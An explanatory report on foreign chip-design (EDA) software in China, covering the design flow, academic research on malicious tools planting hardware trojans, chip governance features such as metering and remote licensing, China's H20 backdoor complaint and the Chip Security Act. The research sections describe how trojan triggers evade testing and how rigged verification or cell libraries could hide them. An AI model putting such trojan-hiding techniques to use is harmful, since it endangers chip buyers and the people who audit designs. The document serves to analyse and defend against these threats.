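# Foreign chip-design software in China and the fear of hidden circuits

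## What does foreign design software do in the making of a Chinese chip?

Engineers design computer chips with software called electronic design automation (EDA). It turns a description of what a chip should do into a drawing that a factory can use to make it, and checks the design along the way. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply most of this software in China. Synopsys and Cadence are Californian. Siemens EDA is an American business, formerly called Mentor Graphics, that the German group Siemens bought in 2017.

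Some people who work on AI governance want chips to carry functions that let outsiders check or limit their use, and foreign design tools look like a possible way to get such functions into Chinese chips. Chinese buyers have reason to fear the same route, because the tools could perhaps add harmful circuits too. How realistic either idea is depends on what the tools do to a design before it reaches the factory.

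### From one sentence to a layout file

Take a small function: a counter that limits how many operations a chip may run. Its specification fits in a sentence. Count the operations, and when the count reaches a limit, refuse further work until somebody loads a new limit. Basu, Saeed and colleagues (2019), in *CAD-Base*, describe the industrial design flow that would carry such a sentence into silicon (CAD, computer-aided design, is an older name for EDA). In outline it runs like this:

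| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Kind of tool, with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | An idea | A description in prose, C or MATLAB | Mostly people |
| Writing the RTL | The specification | Readable code for each clock cycle | People, or high-level synthesis (Cadence Stratus, Siemens Catapult) |
| Verification | RTL and test inputs, or a formal specification | A list of errors, or a proof | Simulators (Synopsys VCS, Siemens ModelSim) and formal tools |
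| Logic synthesis | RTL and a library of gates | A netlist: gates and their connections | Synthesis (Synopsys Design Compiler, Cadence Genus) |
| Equivalence checking | RTL and netlist | A proof that they match, or a counterexample | Equivalence checker (Cadence Conformal) |
| Test insertion | Netlist | Netlist with extra test circuitry | Test tools (Synopsys DFT Compiler, Cadence Modus) |
| Placement and routing | Netlist, constraints, physical data on the gates | Layout | Layout tools (Synopsys IC Compiler, Cadence Encounter) |
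| Timing analysis | Netlist and timing data | The slowest paths | Timing tools (Synopsys PrimeTime, Cadence Tempus) |
| Final checks | Layout, netlist, the factory's rules | A layout file ready to send | Physical verification (Siemens Calibre) |

The counter starts as perhaps a dozen lines of code. They specify that on each tick of the chip's clock, the counter adds one to its stored count if an operation has finished, and raises a stop signal if the count equals the limit. Engineers call this register-transfer level (RTL) code because it describes what moves between registers, the chip's small storage elements, on every cycle. They can write RTL by hand, or write the function in a language like C and let a high-level synthesis tool produce the RTL. The tool assigns each operation to a clock cycle and a piece of hardware.

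The next step is verification, in which engineers run the RTL in a simulator on a large number of inputs and look for wrong behaviour. Suppose the count is 48 bits wide and can reach about 280 trillion. A simulator running a thousand clock cycles a second would need almost 9,000 years to get there. In practice, because the engineers know the limit exists, they set the count to just below it and watch the last few steps. A circuit that activates only under a condition they don't know about would very probably pass the same simulation undetected.

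Formal verification doesn't require engineers to choose test inputs, because it either proves that a property holds for all inputs or produces a counterexample. But the number of possible states grows very quickly with the size of the design. Basu and colleagues note that engineers therefore often check only a limited number of clock cycles, which is practical for large designs but guarantees the property only for those cycles.

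Logic synthesis then turns the RTL into gates. The tool simplifies the logic and picks parts from a library. One library that Synopsys' synthesis tool uses has 177 kinds of gate, each with its own timing and physical data. The counter becomes 48 one-bit memory cells, an adder and a comparator, several hundred gates in all. The Arm Cortex-M0, a very small commercial processor, has 23,260 gates, not counting its memory cells. A person can in principle still read the resulting netlist, but the dozen clear lines of RTL have become parts with machine-generated names. The designer therefore relies on another program, the equivalence checker, to prove that the netlist and the RTL behave alike.

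During test insertion, the software by design adds circuitry that nobody wrote in the RTL. It links the chip's memory cells into long chains so that a factory tester can load a pattern, run the chip for a cycle and read out the result. Anyone who can reach the test port may also be able to read the counter or set it back to zero. A designer who wants a limit that the chip's owner cannot tamper with has to lock that port once testing is over.

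The placement and routing tool gives every gate a position, builds the tree of wires that distributes the clock signal, and connects everything else. It also adds parts, such as amplifiers for long wires. The counter now covers far less than a thousandth of a square millimetre, on an AI chip of several hundred square millimetres. Timing analysis checks millions of paths, including whether a carry can travel from the counter's lowest bit to its highest within one clock cycle. If it cannot, the layout goes back for repair.

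In the final checks, one program measures the shapes against the factory's manufacturing limits, and another works backwards from the shapes to a netlist and compares it with the intended one. Other programs check the power supply and look for wires that current might wear out. The result is a file, often in a format called GDSII, that contains the geometry of every layer. The design company sends it to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Once the foundry has made the chip, input patterns generated earlier by test tools expose manufacturing defects, and validation tools help engineers hunt for functional errors in the finished silicon, where they can observe only a few of the internal signals.

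From synthesis onwards, designers work on output that they never read in full, and they usually cannot read the program that produced it. Basu and colleagues list Synopsys' Design Compiler at roughly 290 megabytes of compiled code and its IC Compiler at about 400. They wrote their paper to show that a malicious tool could exploit designers' dependence on such software.

### Why the tools come with a foundry attached

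Gate libraries and manufacturing limits differ from factory to factory, and even between two processes in the same factory. A foundry packages them as a process design kit (PDK), a set of data files from which the EDA software reads what that process can make, how its transistors behave and which shapes its machines can print. Foundries prepare these files for particular tools and test them with particular versions, so a design company that has picked a foundry has largely picked its tools as well. This is true of both Taiwan's TSMC and China's SMIC. Moving a finished design from one to the other means redoing most of the work below the RTL.

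Richardson and Aarne, in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, estimate that foundries update their PDKs about once a month on average, ranging from every few weeks to every three months. A foundry generally supports only the latest version, so an old copy of a tool gradually stops matching the foundry's process. They argue that this makes pirating advanced tools laborious, and that PDK updates also verify the customer's software licence, so a foundry that cared about piracy would notice it. The evidence is thin. The estimate relies on four Chinese writers, and the licence check is more usually done by the EDA tool itself, which contacts a licence server before it runs. The need to keep up with updates is a more convincing obstacle to piracy than the licence checks, which can fail. Richardson and Aarne cite the Chinese company InnoGrit, which hacked Synopsys licence keys.

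Customers mostly rent the software for a fixed term. Huawei's contracts typically last a year, according to one source that Richardson and Aarne cite, and licences last about three years according to another, though both figures are old. The vendors' accounts show the same pattern. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report to US regulators for the quarter to June, Cadence classes 78% of its revenue as recurring, most of it from software licences, maintenance and services delivered over time. Like a subscription, the fee covers corrections, new versions that match new PDKs, and support engineers who help customers when they have trouble with a design. If a vendor leaves, the installed software runs until the licence lapses, but it becomes less useful each month, most quickly for designs on the newest processes.

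Customers usually download EDA software and run it on their own computers, though all three vendors also offer cloud versions. When the software runs locally, the vendor does not see the customer's design, except for what the customer sends when asking for help. This matters for any scheme to govern chips through the tools.

### How much of China's market the three companies hold

Together the three had more than 70% of the Chinese EDA market in mid-2025, according to *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025) by MLex, a regulatory news service. This is a round figure, best read as a rough estimate. Chinese vendors such as Empyrean compete for the rest. Reinsch and Junusova likewise find the United States dominant worldwide, though its share is slowly declining, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. Their paper comes from the Washington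 think tank CSIS, with funding from the chip-equipment and design-software industries.

Company filings give more reliable figures for how much the vendors, in turn, depend on China. Synopsys' full-year figures come from the *Segment Disclosure* in its annual report, and those for the latest quarter come from its *Form 10-Q* (2026).

| Company and period | Revenue from China | Share of total revenue |
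| --- | --- | --- |
| Synopsys, year to October 2024 | $989.5 million | 16.1% |
| Synopsys, year to October 2025 | $814.3 million | 11.5% |
| Synopsys, quarter to July 2026 | $255.5 million | 10.3% |
| Cadence, quarter to June 2025 | $120.7 million | 9.5% |
| Cadence, quarter to June 2026 | $236.2 million | 14.9% |

China's share of Synopsys' revenue has fallen by more than the company's sales there, because buying Ansys, a large maker of engineering simulation software, in July 2025 raised its total revenue. Synopsys' sales in China fell by 18% in the year to October 2025, but in the first nine months of the next financial year they were 22% higher than a year earlier, with some help from Ansys. Cadence's near-doubling overstates its growth in China, because the weak quarter of 2025 used for comparison overlapped with a temporary US restriction on selling these tools there. At the pace of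 their latest quarters, the two companies' combined revenue from China is nearly $2 billion a year. Siemens reports its EDA business inside a much larger division and publishes no comparable figure.

These sums cover more than EDA, because both companies also sell ready-made circuit blocks and hardware. Core EDA made up only 68% of Cadence's revenue in the June quarter. Synopsys assigns revenue to the place where its licences are located, and Cadence to the country where the customer uses the product. The China figures therefore include a foreign company's design office in Shanghai but exclude a Chinese company's office abroad.

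### Hidden circuits and declared ones

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, concealed change to a circuit. It has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is the harm it does, such as leaking a secret key or disabling part of the chip. Basu and colleagues sort triggers by what sets them off, which can be a particular combination of values at one gate, a particular sequence over many clock cycles (their example is a simple counter), or a physical condition such as temperature. The trojan's designer picks a rare condition so that factory tests miss the trojan and it activates only after long use in the field.

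Bugs, remote-management functions and firmware backdoors are not trojans but can do similar damage, and the operation counter described above shows how they differ. If the engineer mistakenly compares the count with the wrong number and the chip stops a day early, that is a bug, though an attacker who finds it may exploit it. A documented port through which a data centre's operator can reset the count or switch the chip off is a remote-management function, which servers commonly have. If the chip's firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs it) accepts an undocumented password that resets the count, that is a firmware backdoor. The supplier can remove it with an update, which would not remove a trojan built into the chip's gates.

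A backdoor is any hidden means of access or control, whether in circuits, firmware or software. A trojan is a backdoor only if it gives someone access or control, so one that just destroys the chip on a certain date does not count. In practice, trojans are hard to tell from bugs, because the difference is intent and a careful attacker would choose a change that looks like a mistake.

A governance feature is a function built into an AI chip so that someone can check or enforce rules on its use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls these features "hardware-enabled mechanisms" and describes several.

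- Location verification: the chip periodically exchanges a short signal with servers at known places. No signal outruns light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.
- Metering: the chip keeps a record of how much computation it has done.
- Licensing: the chip needs a valid licence to run, uses it up as it works, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out.

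None of these means much unless the outsider knows which chip is responding and what firmware it runs. Attestation provides that information. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip. The outsider sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns that number with a fingerprint of its firmware, signed with the key. The outsider then checks the signature. According to CNAS, Google already verifies remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. The signature confirms the chip's identity and firmware but not its circuits, so a chip with a trojan could still produce a valid one. CNAS also warns that commercial mechanisms generally do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, which is the situation facing anyone who tries to meter a chip in its owner's data centre.

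The licensing feature counts operations, compares the count with a limit and stops the chip. A trojan with a counter as its trigger and a shutdown as its payload does the same, and the two could be identical gate for gate. The differences lie outside the circuit: whether the specification and the manual mention the feature, whether the buyer agreed to it, and who holds the key that issues new licences, which may be the owner, the manufacturer or a government.

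Disclosing a mechanism does not settle whether it is a backdoor. CNAS gives Apple's Secure Enclave, which lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on an iPhone, as an example of a good mechanism, and the Clipper chip as a bad one. The US National Security Agency designed Clipper to encrypt telephone calls, with a built-in way for officials to access the private data. The government announced the scheme in 1993 and said that two of its own agencies would keep the keys. People still called it a backdoor because the government held the keys.

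## Could a design tool plant a hidden circuit without the designer noticing?

Researchers have altered or imitated chip-design software so that it adds hidden functions to circuits, weakens them electrically or conceals faults from the people checking them. They worked on small designs, largely with open-source tools, and some of their changes would pass the checks a design company normally runs. Whether a commercial tool could do this to a Chinese AI chip depends on which step the tool performs and who supplies the program that checks that step. The tool would also have to identify what to alter in a design the toolmaker has never seen.

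### The warning of 2008

Roy, Koushanfar and Markov pointed out in *Circuit CAD Tools as a Security Threat* (2008) that an attacker could plant trojans at nearly any point from logic synthesis to test insertion. The attacker could alter the tool itself or the scripts that companies write to run it. A script can edit the RTL before synthesis or the netlist afterwards, so altering the scripts works even with commercial tools whose source code the attacker doesn't have. Tools used later in the design process then treat the addition as an ordinary part of the design and lay it out with everything else.

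Cryptographic circuits, for example, are attractive targets and easy to recognise, because standard ciphers use published constants and fixed rearrangements of bits. DES, an older cipher, has at least six distinctive 32-bit rearrangements. AES, its successor, uses a substitution table with eight input bits, so a program can identify the table by trying all 256 inputs. Once the design tool has found such a block, it can swap in a weakened copy that behaves normally until a trigger activates it.

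The paper is a short outline and reports no measurements. Its lasting contribution is the explanation of why ordinary testing would miss the result.

### How rare a trigger has to be

Suppose a trojan activates when 32 wires carry one particular combination of ones and zeros. There are about 4.3 billion combinations, so a tester that tries a billion random inputs a second will probably hit the right one within seconds. With 64 wires, the tester needs centuries. With 128 wires, a year of testing covers about 2^55 of the 2^128 combinations, so the chance of setting off the trojan is about one in 10^22.

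Each extra wire doubles the tester's work and requires the attacker to add a gate or two. Comparing 128 wires with a fixed value takes fewer than 260 simple gates, which is about 1% of the Arm Cortex-M0 and far too little to notice on an AI chip.

The trigger can also be a timer. Roy and colleagues suggest a hidden counter that keeps the trojan inactive for several hours to several weeks, which would outlast even very rigorous factory tests. A one-gigahertz chip runs through about 600 trillion clock cycles in a week, which a 50-bit counter can count but a simulator could never reach. The attacker can also require a secret input so that the trojan doesn't activate by accident after the delay.

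If the trojan is already in the netlist when the software generates the factory's test patterns, those patterns cover the trojan's gates along with the rest, so the factory checks the trojan for manufacturing defects too.

Formal verification handles rare inputs better than random testing does. Basu and colleagues describe a trojan that leaks part of an AES key after four particular 128-bit values arrive in order. Random testing would almost never find it. A formal tool found trojans of this kind in less than half a minute if it explored at least four clock cycles. A malicious verification tool could therefore hide such a trojan by exploring fewer cycles.

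### What a malicious tool could do at each step

Basu and colleagues built or imitated a malicious tool for almost every stage of the design flow. They modified open-source programs where they could. They had no source code for the commercial programs, so they imitated a malicious version with scripts or an altered library.

| Stage | What the malicious tool changes | What they tested | Measured effect | What could catch it |
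| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-level synthesis | Adds a hidden function, or makes a cipher stop early | Bambu (open-source), on standard C benchmarks | Area up by under 5% on average and 13% at most; under 2% for the cipher | No established check; equivalence checking starts from the altered RTL |
| Verification | Explores fewer clock cycles, or skips some properties | SymbiYosys (open-source), on designs with known trojans or bugs | Misses the trojan in the Cortex-M0 at 3 cycles, finds it at 4 | A bug that the designers plant on purpose; an unusually short running time |
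| Logic synthesis | Adds states or transitions to the control logic | A three-state example circuit | Area up by 14% | Equivalence checking |
| Placement and routing: electrical damage | Crowds wires together, or weakens the power supply to some gates | Cadence Encounter, imitated by script, on eight designs; power cuts on the Cortex-M0 | More wire pairs at risk of interference in every design | Final electrical checks, unless the tool gives them a false netlist |
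| Placement and routing: added logic | Puts a trojan only into the version that goes to the factory | No experiment | None | Comparing that version with the synthesised netlist |
| Timing analysis | Reports false delays | Synopsys PrimeTime with an altered library, on nine designs | More chips with timing faults pass the factory test | A second timing tool |
| Validation of finished chips | Picks less informative signals to record | SigSeT (free), on six designs | Ability to reconstruct unrecorded signals down by up to 3.8% | A second selection tool |
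| Factory test | Leaves some faults out of the test patterns | Atalanta (open-source), on small benchmarks | Fault coverage down by up to 1.17% | A second test tool |

High-level synthesis is the best stage at which to hide a circuit. Some of a chip's adders and multipliers are idle in many clock cycles, and the altered Bambu used these for a hidden calculation, so the circuit ran no slower. A preset sequence of inputs made the circuit produce plausible but wrong results. A second experiment targeted AES with a 192-bit key, which repeats its scrambling step 12 times. Once triggered, the altered circuit counted the repetitions in twos and so did only six. Basu and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can recover the key if the step is repeated eight times or fewer.

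A designer would struggle to notice the extra area, because there is no clean version to compare it with. The C code doesn't specify what happens in each clock cycle, and Basu and colleagues judged in 2019 that the methods for proving that C and RTL agree were immature. The extra area also makes up a smaller percentage of larger designs, since the trigger stays the same size. Engineers who write their RTL by hand avoid this risk because they don't use this kind of tool.

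The sabotaged verification tool can help hide a trojan that someone else has put in the chip, but it adds nothing to the chip itself. On the Cortex-M0, an honest check of four cycles took 47 seconds, while the sabotaged tool stopped after three and took 27, so a designer who timed the run might become suspicious. A better test is to plant a bug that appears only in the last cycle requested. If the tool passes the design, it has stopped early. Honest tools also miss trojans. Two, both in a small processor, went undetected even in the full five-cycle check, and detecting them would have taken more than 100 cycles.

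The timing and test attacks are weaker still. They let defective chips through, which costs the design company money, but they would help someone install a trojan only if a foundry cooperated. Basu and colleagues rate high-level synthesis, verification, and placement and routing as the high-impact stages. Of these, only high-level synthesis was supported by an experiment in which the tool itself added a working trojan.

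### Why equivalence checking exposes most changes to the netlist

Logic synthesis is one of the better-guarded steps, even though it looks like the obvious place for an attack. Suppose the synthesis tool adds gates to the earlier operation counter that suppress the stop signal whenever 128 input wires carry a secret value. An equivalence checker derives one logical formula for the stop signal from the RTL and another from the netlist, then searches for an input on which they differ. The secret value is such an input, so the checker reports a mismatch, however rare the value is in use. Adding a hidden delay counter doesn't help the attacker much, because its memory cells have no counterpart in the RTL.

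Checking a circuit against its RTL can miss a trojan if the RTL leaves the circuit's behaviour undefined in some situation, because any behaviour there can count as a match. An earlier research team hid a trojan this way. Basu and colleagues reply that commercial designers avoid this style of code and that ordinary code-checking tools flag it. Circuit size is a harder problem. Polian, Becker and Regazzoni, in *Trojans in Early Design Steps*, note that formal tools cannot handle circuits of arbitrary size, and that engineers who simplify a design to make it manageable may remove the trojan from the version they check.

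Saravanan, Patnala and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence in *SynFuzz* that real errors go undetected. They fed the same inputs to the RTL and the netlist of several open-source designs and looked for differences. They found seven previously unknown bugs in three processors and an encryption circuit, and report that Conformal, Cadence's equivalence checker, missed them. They give few details of how they set Conformal up, so it is hard to tell how far the checker itself was at fault. The bugs were also accidental, and a deliberate change might be easier or harder to find.

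The larger weakness is that one company may supply both the synthesis tool and the equivalence checker, as Cadence and Synopsys do. Basu and colleagues conclude that an attack through logic synthesis succeeds only if the checker is also rigged to hide it, and they advise companies to buy design tools from one vendor and verification tools from another. Two competitors are unlikely to insert the same fault. If their tools give conflicting results, the designer knows that something is wrong, though not which tool to trust.

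This protects well against a single dishonest vendor or a hacker who has altered a single product. It helps a Chinese company that fears the US government less. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA, though German-owned, is based in the United States, so Washington could put pressure on all three. An independent checker for that company would have to be Chinese or open-source, but it wouldn't need to match the foreign synthesis tool in quality, because checking a computation can be easier than performing it. Roy and colleagues make this point about monitoring circuits on a running chip, but the same reasoning applies to design software.

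Researchers disagree about whether designers would notice a trojan added by a placement and routing tool. The tool writes out two netlists, one for timing analysis and formal verification and one to accompany the layout. Basu and colleagues argue that a malicious tool could put a trojan in only the second, since nobody compares the two. They add that no software exists to turn a layout back into a netlist. Polian and colleagues call layout trojans "perhaps the least problematic threat", because widely used programs already prove that a layout matches its gates.

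Basu and colleagues overstate the gap here, because those programs do recover a netlist from the shapes. But their attack still works if the company compares the layout with the netlist that the malicious tool wrote, because the trojan is in both. It fails if the company first compares that netlist with the RTL, using a checker made by someone else. The remedy is therefore mostly to run existing checks on the right files.

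### Cells that differ from their description

An equivalence checker relies on the cell library for the function of each kind of gate, so if the library is wrong, the checker can pass a bad circuit. Saravanan and colleagues altered an open-source library to misdescribe certain cells and list them as small, so that the synthesis tool would favour them. In the arithmetic unit of the or1200, an open-source processor, the tool replaced 439 correct gates with the mislabelled ones. In a more targeted attack on the circuit that selects the processor's operands, the good and bad netlists both had 1,056 cells, with the same area and power. The equivalence checker Conformal passed the altered processor.

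They produced a processor that calculates wrongly, which is easier to notice than a trojan that stays inactive until triggered. Simulating the netlist with accurate descriptions of the cells exposes the error. Saravanan and colleagues also recommend synthesising the design with different tools and libraries and comparing each result with the RTL.

Two papers from July 2026 describe stealthier versions. In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, the malicious logic sits inside cells that otherwise work as described. The synthesis tool uses these cells like any others, and the netlist keeps its normal structure, so detectors that look for odd patterns of gates find nothing. *LIB-TRAP* converts two existing libraries into malicious ones and applies them to an AES circuit, an Ethernet controller and a circuit that moves data in memory. That attack needs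 a dishonest foundry to replace inactive trojan cells with active ones during manufacture.

Cell libraries come with the foundry's PDK, so a foundry or library supplier could carry out these attacks more easily than an EDA vendor could. A Chinese company that designs chips for SMIC would worry about them only if it distrusted SMIC, which is also Chinese.

### A state that orders its vendors to cheat

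Basu and colleagues give two reasons why a vendor might ship a malicious tool. The first is commercial, since EDA companies sell ready-made circuit blocks in competition with some of their own customers and could quietly degrade a rival's product. The second, which is closer to what China fears, is that the country where the tools originate could compel its companies, on grounds of national interest, to ship versions that insert backdoors into chips designed elsewhere. Basu and colleagues write that the country would then almost own and control those chips.

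A backdoor is useful only if somebody can get the trigger to the chip, and an AI chip in a guarded data centre may receive nothing from outside except data and programs that its owner has chosen to load. These could carry a trigger, but the attacker would have to get it into them. A trojan that counts clock cycles and then shuts the chip down needs no outside trigger, but it acts on a schedule fixed years in advance.

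The harder part is getting the trojan into the right place. Somebody who attacks one known design can study it for months, but a vendor ships the same program to hundreds of customers and usually never sees their designs. Basu and colleagues suggest two ways around this. EDA developers leave hidden debugging modes in their products, and an insider at the design company could switch on a malicious one. Without an insider, the tool would have to search each design for a recognisable pattern, such as the repeated steps of AES.

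Polian and colleagues broke the second option into its parts. The tool must find a suitable target, generate a harmful circuit that fits it, and hide that circuit from every later check. It must do all this automatically and get it right the first time. They considered such a tool possible and dangerous, but wrote that nobody had explored in detail how to build the parts.

In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) automated some of this work. Their software reads a large netlist, finds regions where signals rarely change and inserts patterns resembling a trigger and payload. It handles designs with up to millions of connections, and the machine-learning detectors they tried failed to find the insertions. They built it to test detectors, so the inserted patterns leave the chip's visible behaviour unchanged. Their result suggests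 that a tool can find a rarely active region of a large design by itself, but finding the circuit that holds a secret key or enforces a limit on use requires knowing what the gates are for.

A design tool would need to recognise less of a chip's design to shut the chip down than to steal its secrets. To steal a key, the tool would have to find the cipher, which is feasible for AES because everybody implements the same standard. Subtly corrupting the arithmetic of an unfamiliar AI processor would take much more knowledge. Shutting a chip down takes very little, because the placement and routing tool builds the clock network itself and every part of the chip depends on that network. The tool could also target particular customers, because it contacts a licence server before it runs and could identify the company that way. None of these papers demonstrates such a kill switch in a commercial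 tool, and the added gates would still have to pass an equivalence check.

Polian and colleagues think vendors' interests are the main safeguard. If customers caught a large vendor planting trojans, the discovery would devastate the company and the whole industry. Following secret government orders carries a similar risk, because other countries would break with the vendor and pay for national alternatives. This argument is reasonable for trojans planted in many customers' designs, since each additional customer is another chance of discovery. It is less reassuring for a single operation against one important target. China already supports domestic EDA companies, so foreign vendors face part of the penalty for being caught even though no offence has been proven.

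### Tools that somebody else has tampered with

Polian and colleagues consider a malicious vendor less realistic than a hacker who breaks into the design company's network and replaces a genuine tool, or one module of it, with a malicious copy. Changing a default setting may be enough, because companies configure these programs heavily through scripts. With the same access, the hacker could also stop a verification program from running, or replace a protected circuit block with an unprotected one that computes the same results. The hacker risks far less than a vendor would, since the culprits in such break-ins often remain unknown.

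An attacker may be able to tamper with a design by exploiting bugs in the design tools. In *HeisenTrojans*, Mavurapu, Shan and colleagues (2023) fed many malformed inputs to six open-source EDA programs, found 37 distinct bugs and judged 12 of them exploitable. For one synthesis tool, they wrote a circuit description that made the program run code of their choosing, which printed a harmless message in the demonstration. The description attacks the designer's computer but produces legitimate hardware, so checking the circuit reveals nothing wrong. A supplier of circuit blocks could send a customer such a description and, after a further step to gain full control of the customer's machine, tamper with the tools on it. Mavurapu and colleagues did not test commercial programs, for which this method is slow and unreliable without source code.

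Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) examine the third-party code in EDA tools in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*. More than 90% of the functions in Yosys, a popular open-source synthesis tool, come from outside libraries built into it. Some of the libraries in EDA tools are over a decade old. Commercial products also use third-party code, and Cadence has warned investors that open-source components may introduce vulnerabilities.

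Hashmat and colleagues built a model of how software attacks could harm a chip design. They collected seven categories of attack from earlier research, eight capabilities that these might give an attacker and eight kinds of harm to the design. A program then linked the categories into chains wherever the researchers had judged that one could lead to the next, and added the design stage and the result to each chain. One chain leads from a compromised tool to control over what the tool runs, and then to a leak of the design during logic synthesis.

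The program produced 717 of these chains, which the paper calls attack paths. Hashmat and colleagues rated 60 as highly feasible, 346 as medium and 311 as low, based on how much evidence they found in open-source tools. Hardware trojans and backdoors make up the largest group, with 216 paths, but none of these was rated highly feasible. The highly feasible paths end in disruption of the design process or crude tampering with the design.

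The researchers carried out three attacks, all on Yosys, by making it load a fake version of a common software library. The first attack copied the design to another file. The second gave Yosys an empty or fake file in place of the real RTL. The third inserted a line naming a non-existent gate, which broke the netlist and made the later steps fail. A designer would soon notice that something had gone wrong in the second or third attack. The first is a serious threat to a company's secrets, but none of the three planted a working trojan.

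A path in the model means only that its links are compatible in principle. An attacker would still have to get the false library onto a particular company's computers, write code that alters a particular design to some purpose, and get the result past later checks. The experiments started with the false library already in place and didn't attempt to evade any checks. The feasibility ratings are also a poor guide to difficulty. All 60 paths rated highly feasible damage a design or make it unavailable, so they exclude the copying attack, which worked. Hashmat and colleagues say that the ratings do not validate the attacks.

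### Has it ever happened?

In the Intel white paper *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, Areno (2020) set out to list the known kinds of attack on the chip supply chain, with published examples. Areno includes design tools and warns that they could add trojan circuits or send design files to an outsider. The examples for design tools are malware for AutoCAD, a general technical drawing program, and a dissertation about compilers that insert backdoors into software. Neither involves a chip-design tool that planted a trojan. The academic papers on malicious EDA tools, from Roy and colleagues in 2008 to Hashmat and colleagues in 2026, name no commercial tool that did so either.

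The absence of published cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Areno's list is six years old and isn't presented as complete, and a successful trojan would be unlikely to appear on it. The absence is stronger evidence against routine insertion. A vendor that altered many customers' chips over many years would have had to get past many engineers, some of them using a competitor's checker, without any of them publishing what they found.

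## Why does each side fear hidden circuits in the other's products?

China and the United States restrict each other's chips partly because they fear hidden functions, though nobody has published a case of a chip-design tool inserting a trojan. Nearly all their public complaints concern finished products. China's best-known complaint is about an American AI chip, and the main American law on the subject bars federal agencies from buying chips from three Chinese manufacturers. Intelligence agencies have sabotaged equipment on its way to foreign customers, but in the proven cases they did so by rigging ciphers or opening parcels, without using chip-design software.

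### China's complaint about the H20

Nvidia, the largest American maker of AI chips, designed the H20 for China, with reduced performance to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. About two weeks later, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting documents.

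The CAC published no technical findings. In TRT World's translation, it gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts, whom it didn't name, had revealed that Nvidia's chips have mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The Chinese wording is looser and calls the technology mature, which could mean that Nvidia had put it into the H20 or only that Nvidia knew how to build it. The CAC offered no evidence that the H20 contained the technology, and knowing how to build it would not amount to a backdoor.

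Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips contain no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Five days later, its chief security officer argued in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors should never have kill switches, which let somebody disable a chip remotely. Nvidia knows its own design and would lose a great deal if caught lying. But a company under a secret government order would issue the same denial, so the denial can't reassure anyone who suspects such an order.

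Even Chinese experts who defended the summons spoke of the risks as a possibility. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, called the summons normal international practice and described what would happen to Nvidia if the risks proved real.

A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, but other measures followed. By mid-August 2025 the authorities had sent notices to various companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). As far as is publicly known, the CAC has neither confirmed a backdoor in the H20 nor cleared the chip.

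Washington later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under licence, but by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped these sales and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. It is hard to say how much security fears contributed to the halt in H200 sales, because China also wants its companies to buy Chinese AI chips, and an accusation of backdoors helps with that even if it is false.

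Nvidia was the third large American chip company to face such a charge in little more than two years. In May 2023 the CAC barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the memory maker Micron, citing serious security problems that it did not describe. In October 2024 the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body close to the CAC, called for a review of Intel's products. It alleged that the Management Engine, a small separate processor in Intel's chipsets, gave the US National Security Agency (NSA) a backdoor. There is a little more evidence for that charge. Intel sells remote-management functions that run on this processor, and *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) cites an exploitable vulnerability in them. But the functions are documented, and the vulnerability doesn't show that Intel put it there for the NSA.

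### What the Chip Security Act would require

The tracking proposal that the CAC had in mind is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the House a week later. The bill is meant to stop smugglers from diverting American AI chips to China. It applies to finished chips and does not mention design tools.

The bill has changed a good deal since then. The table compares the original, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered as an addition to the annual defence bill in June 2026. The final wording may differ again.

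| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First requirement for exported AI chips | Location verification | A reliable way to tell whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Examples of acceptable methods | None listed | On-site audits, periodic declarations by a trusted company, location checks by signal |
| Further functions to study | Protection against tampering, checks on what the chip is computing, ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips | Protection against tampering, and any other method of preventing unauthorised use |
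| Aims of the further functions | Include any US security or foreign-policy objective the Commerce Secretary considers appropriate | Mainly export compliance, detecting smuggling and US technology leadership |
| If the Secretary finds a further function appropriate | Must require it | May require it |
| Kill switches | No clause | Nothing directs the Secretary to require one |
| Changes to the hardware | No clause | Nothing directs the Secretary to require them for location checks |

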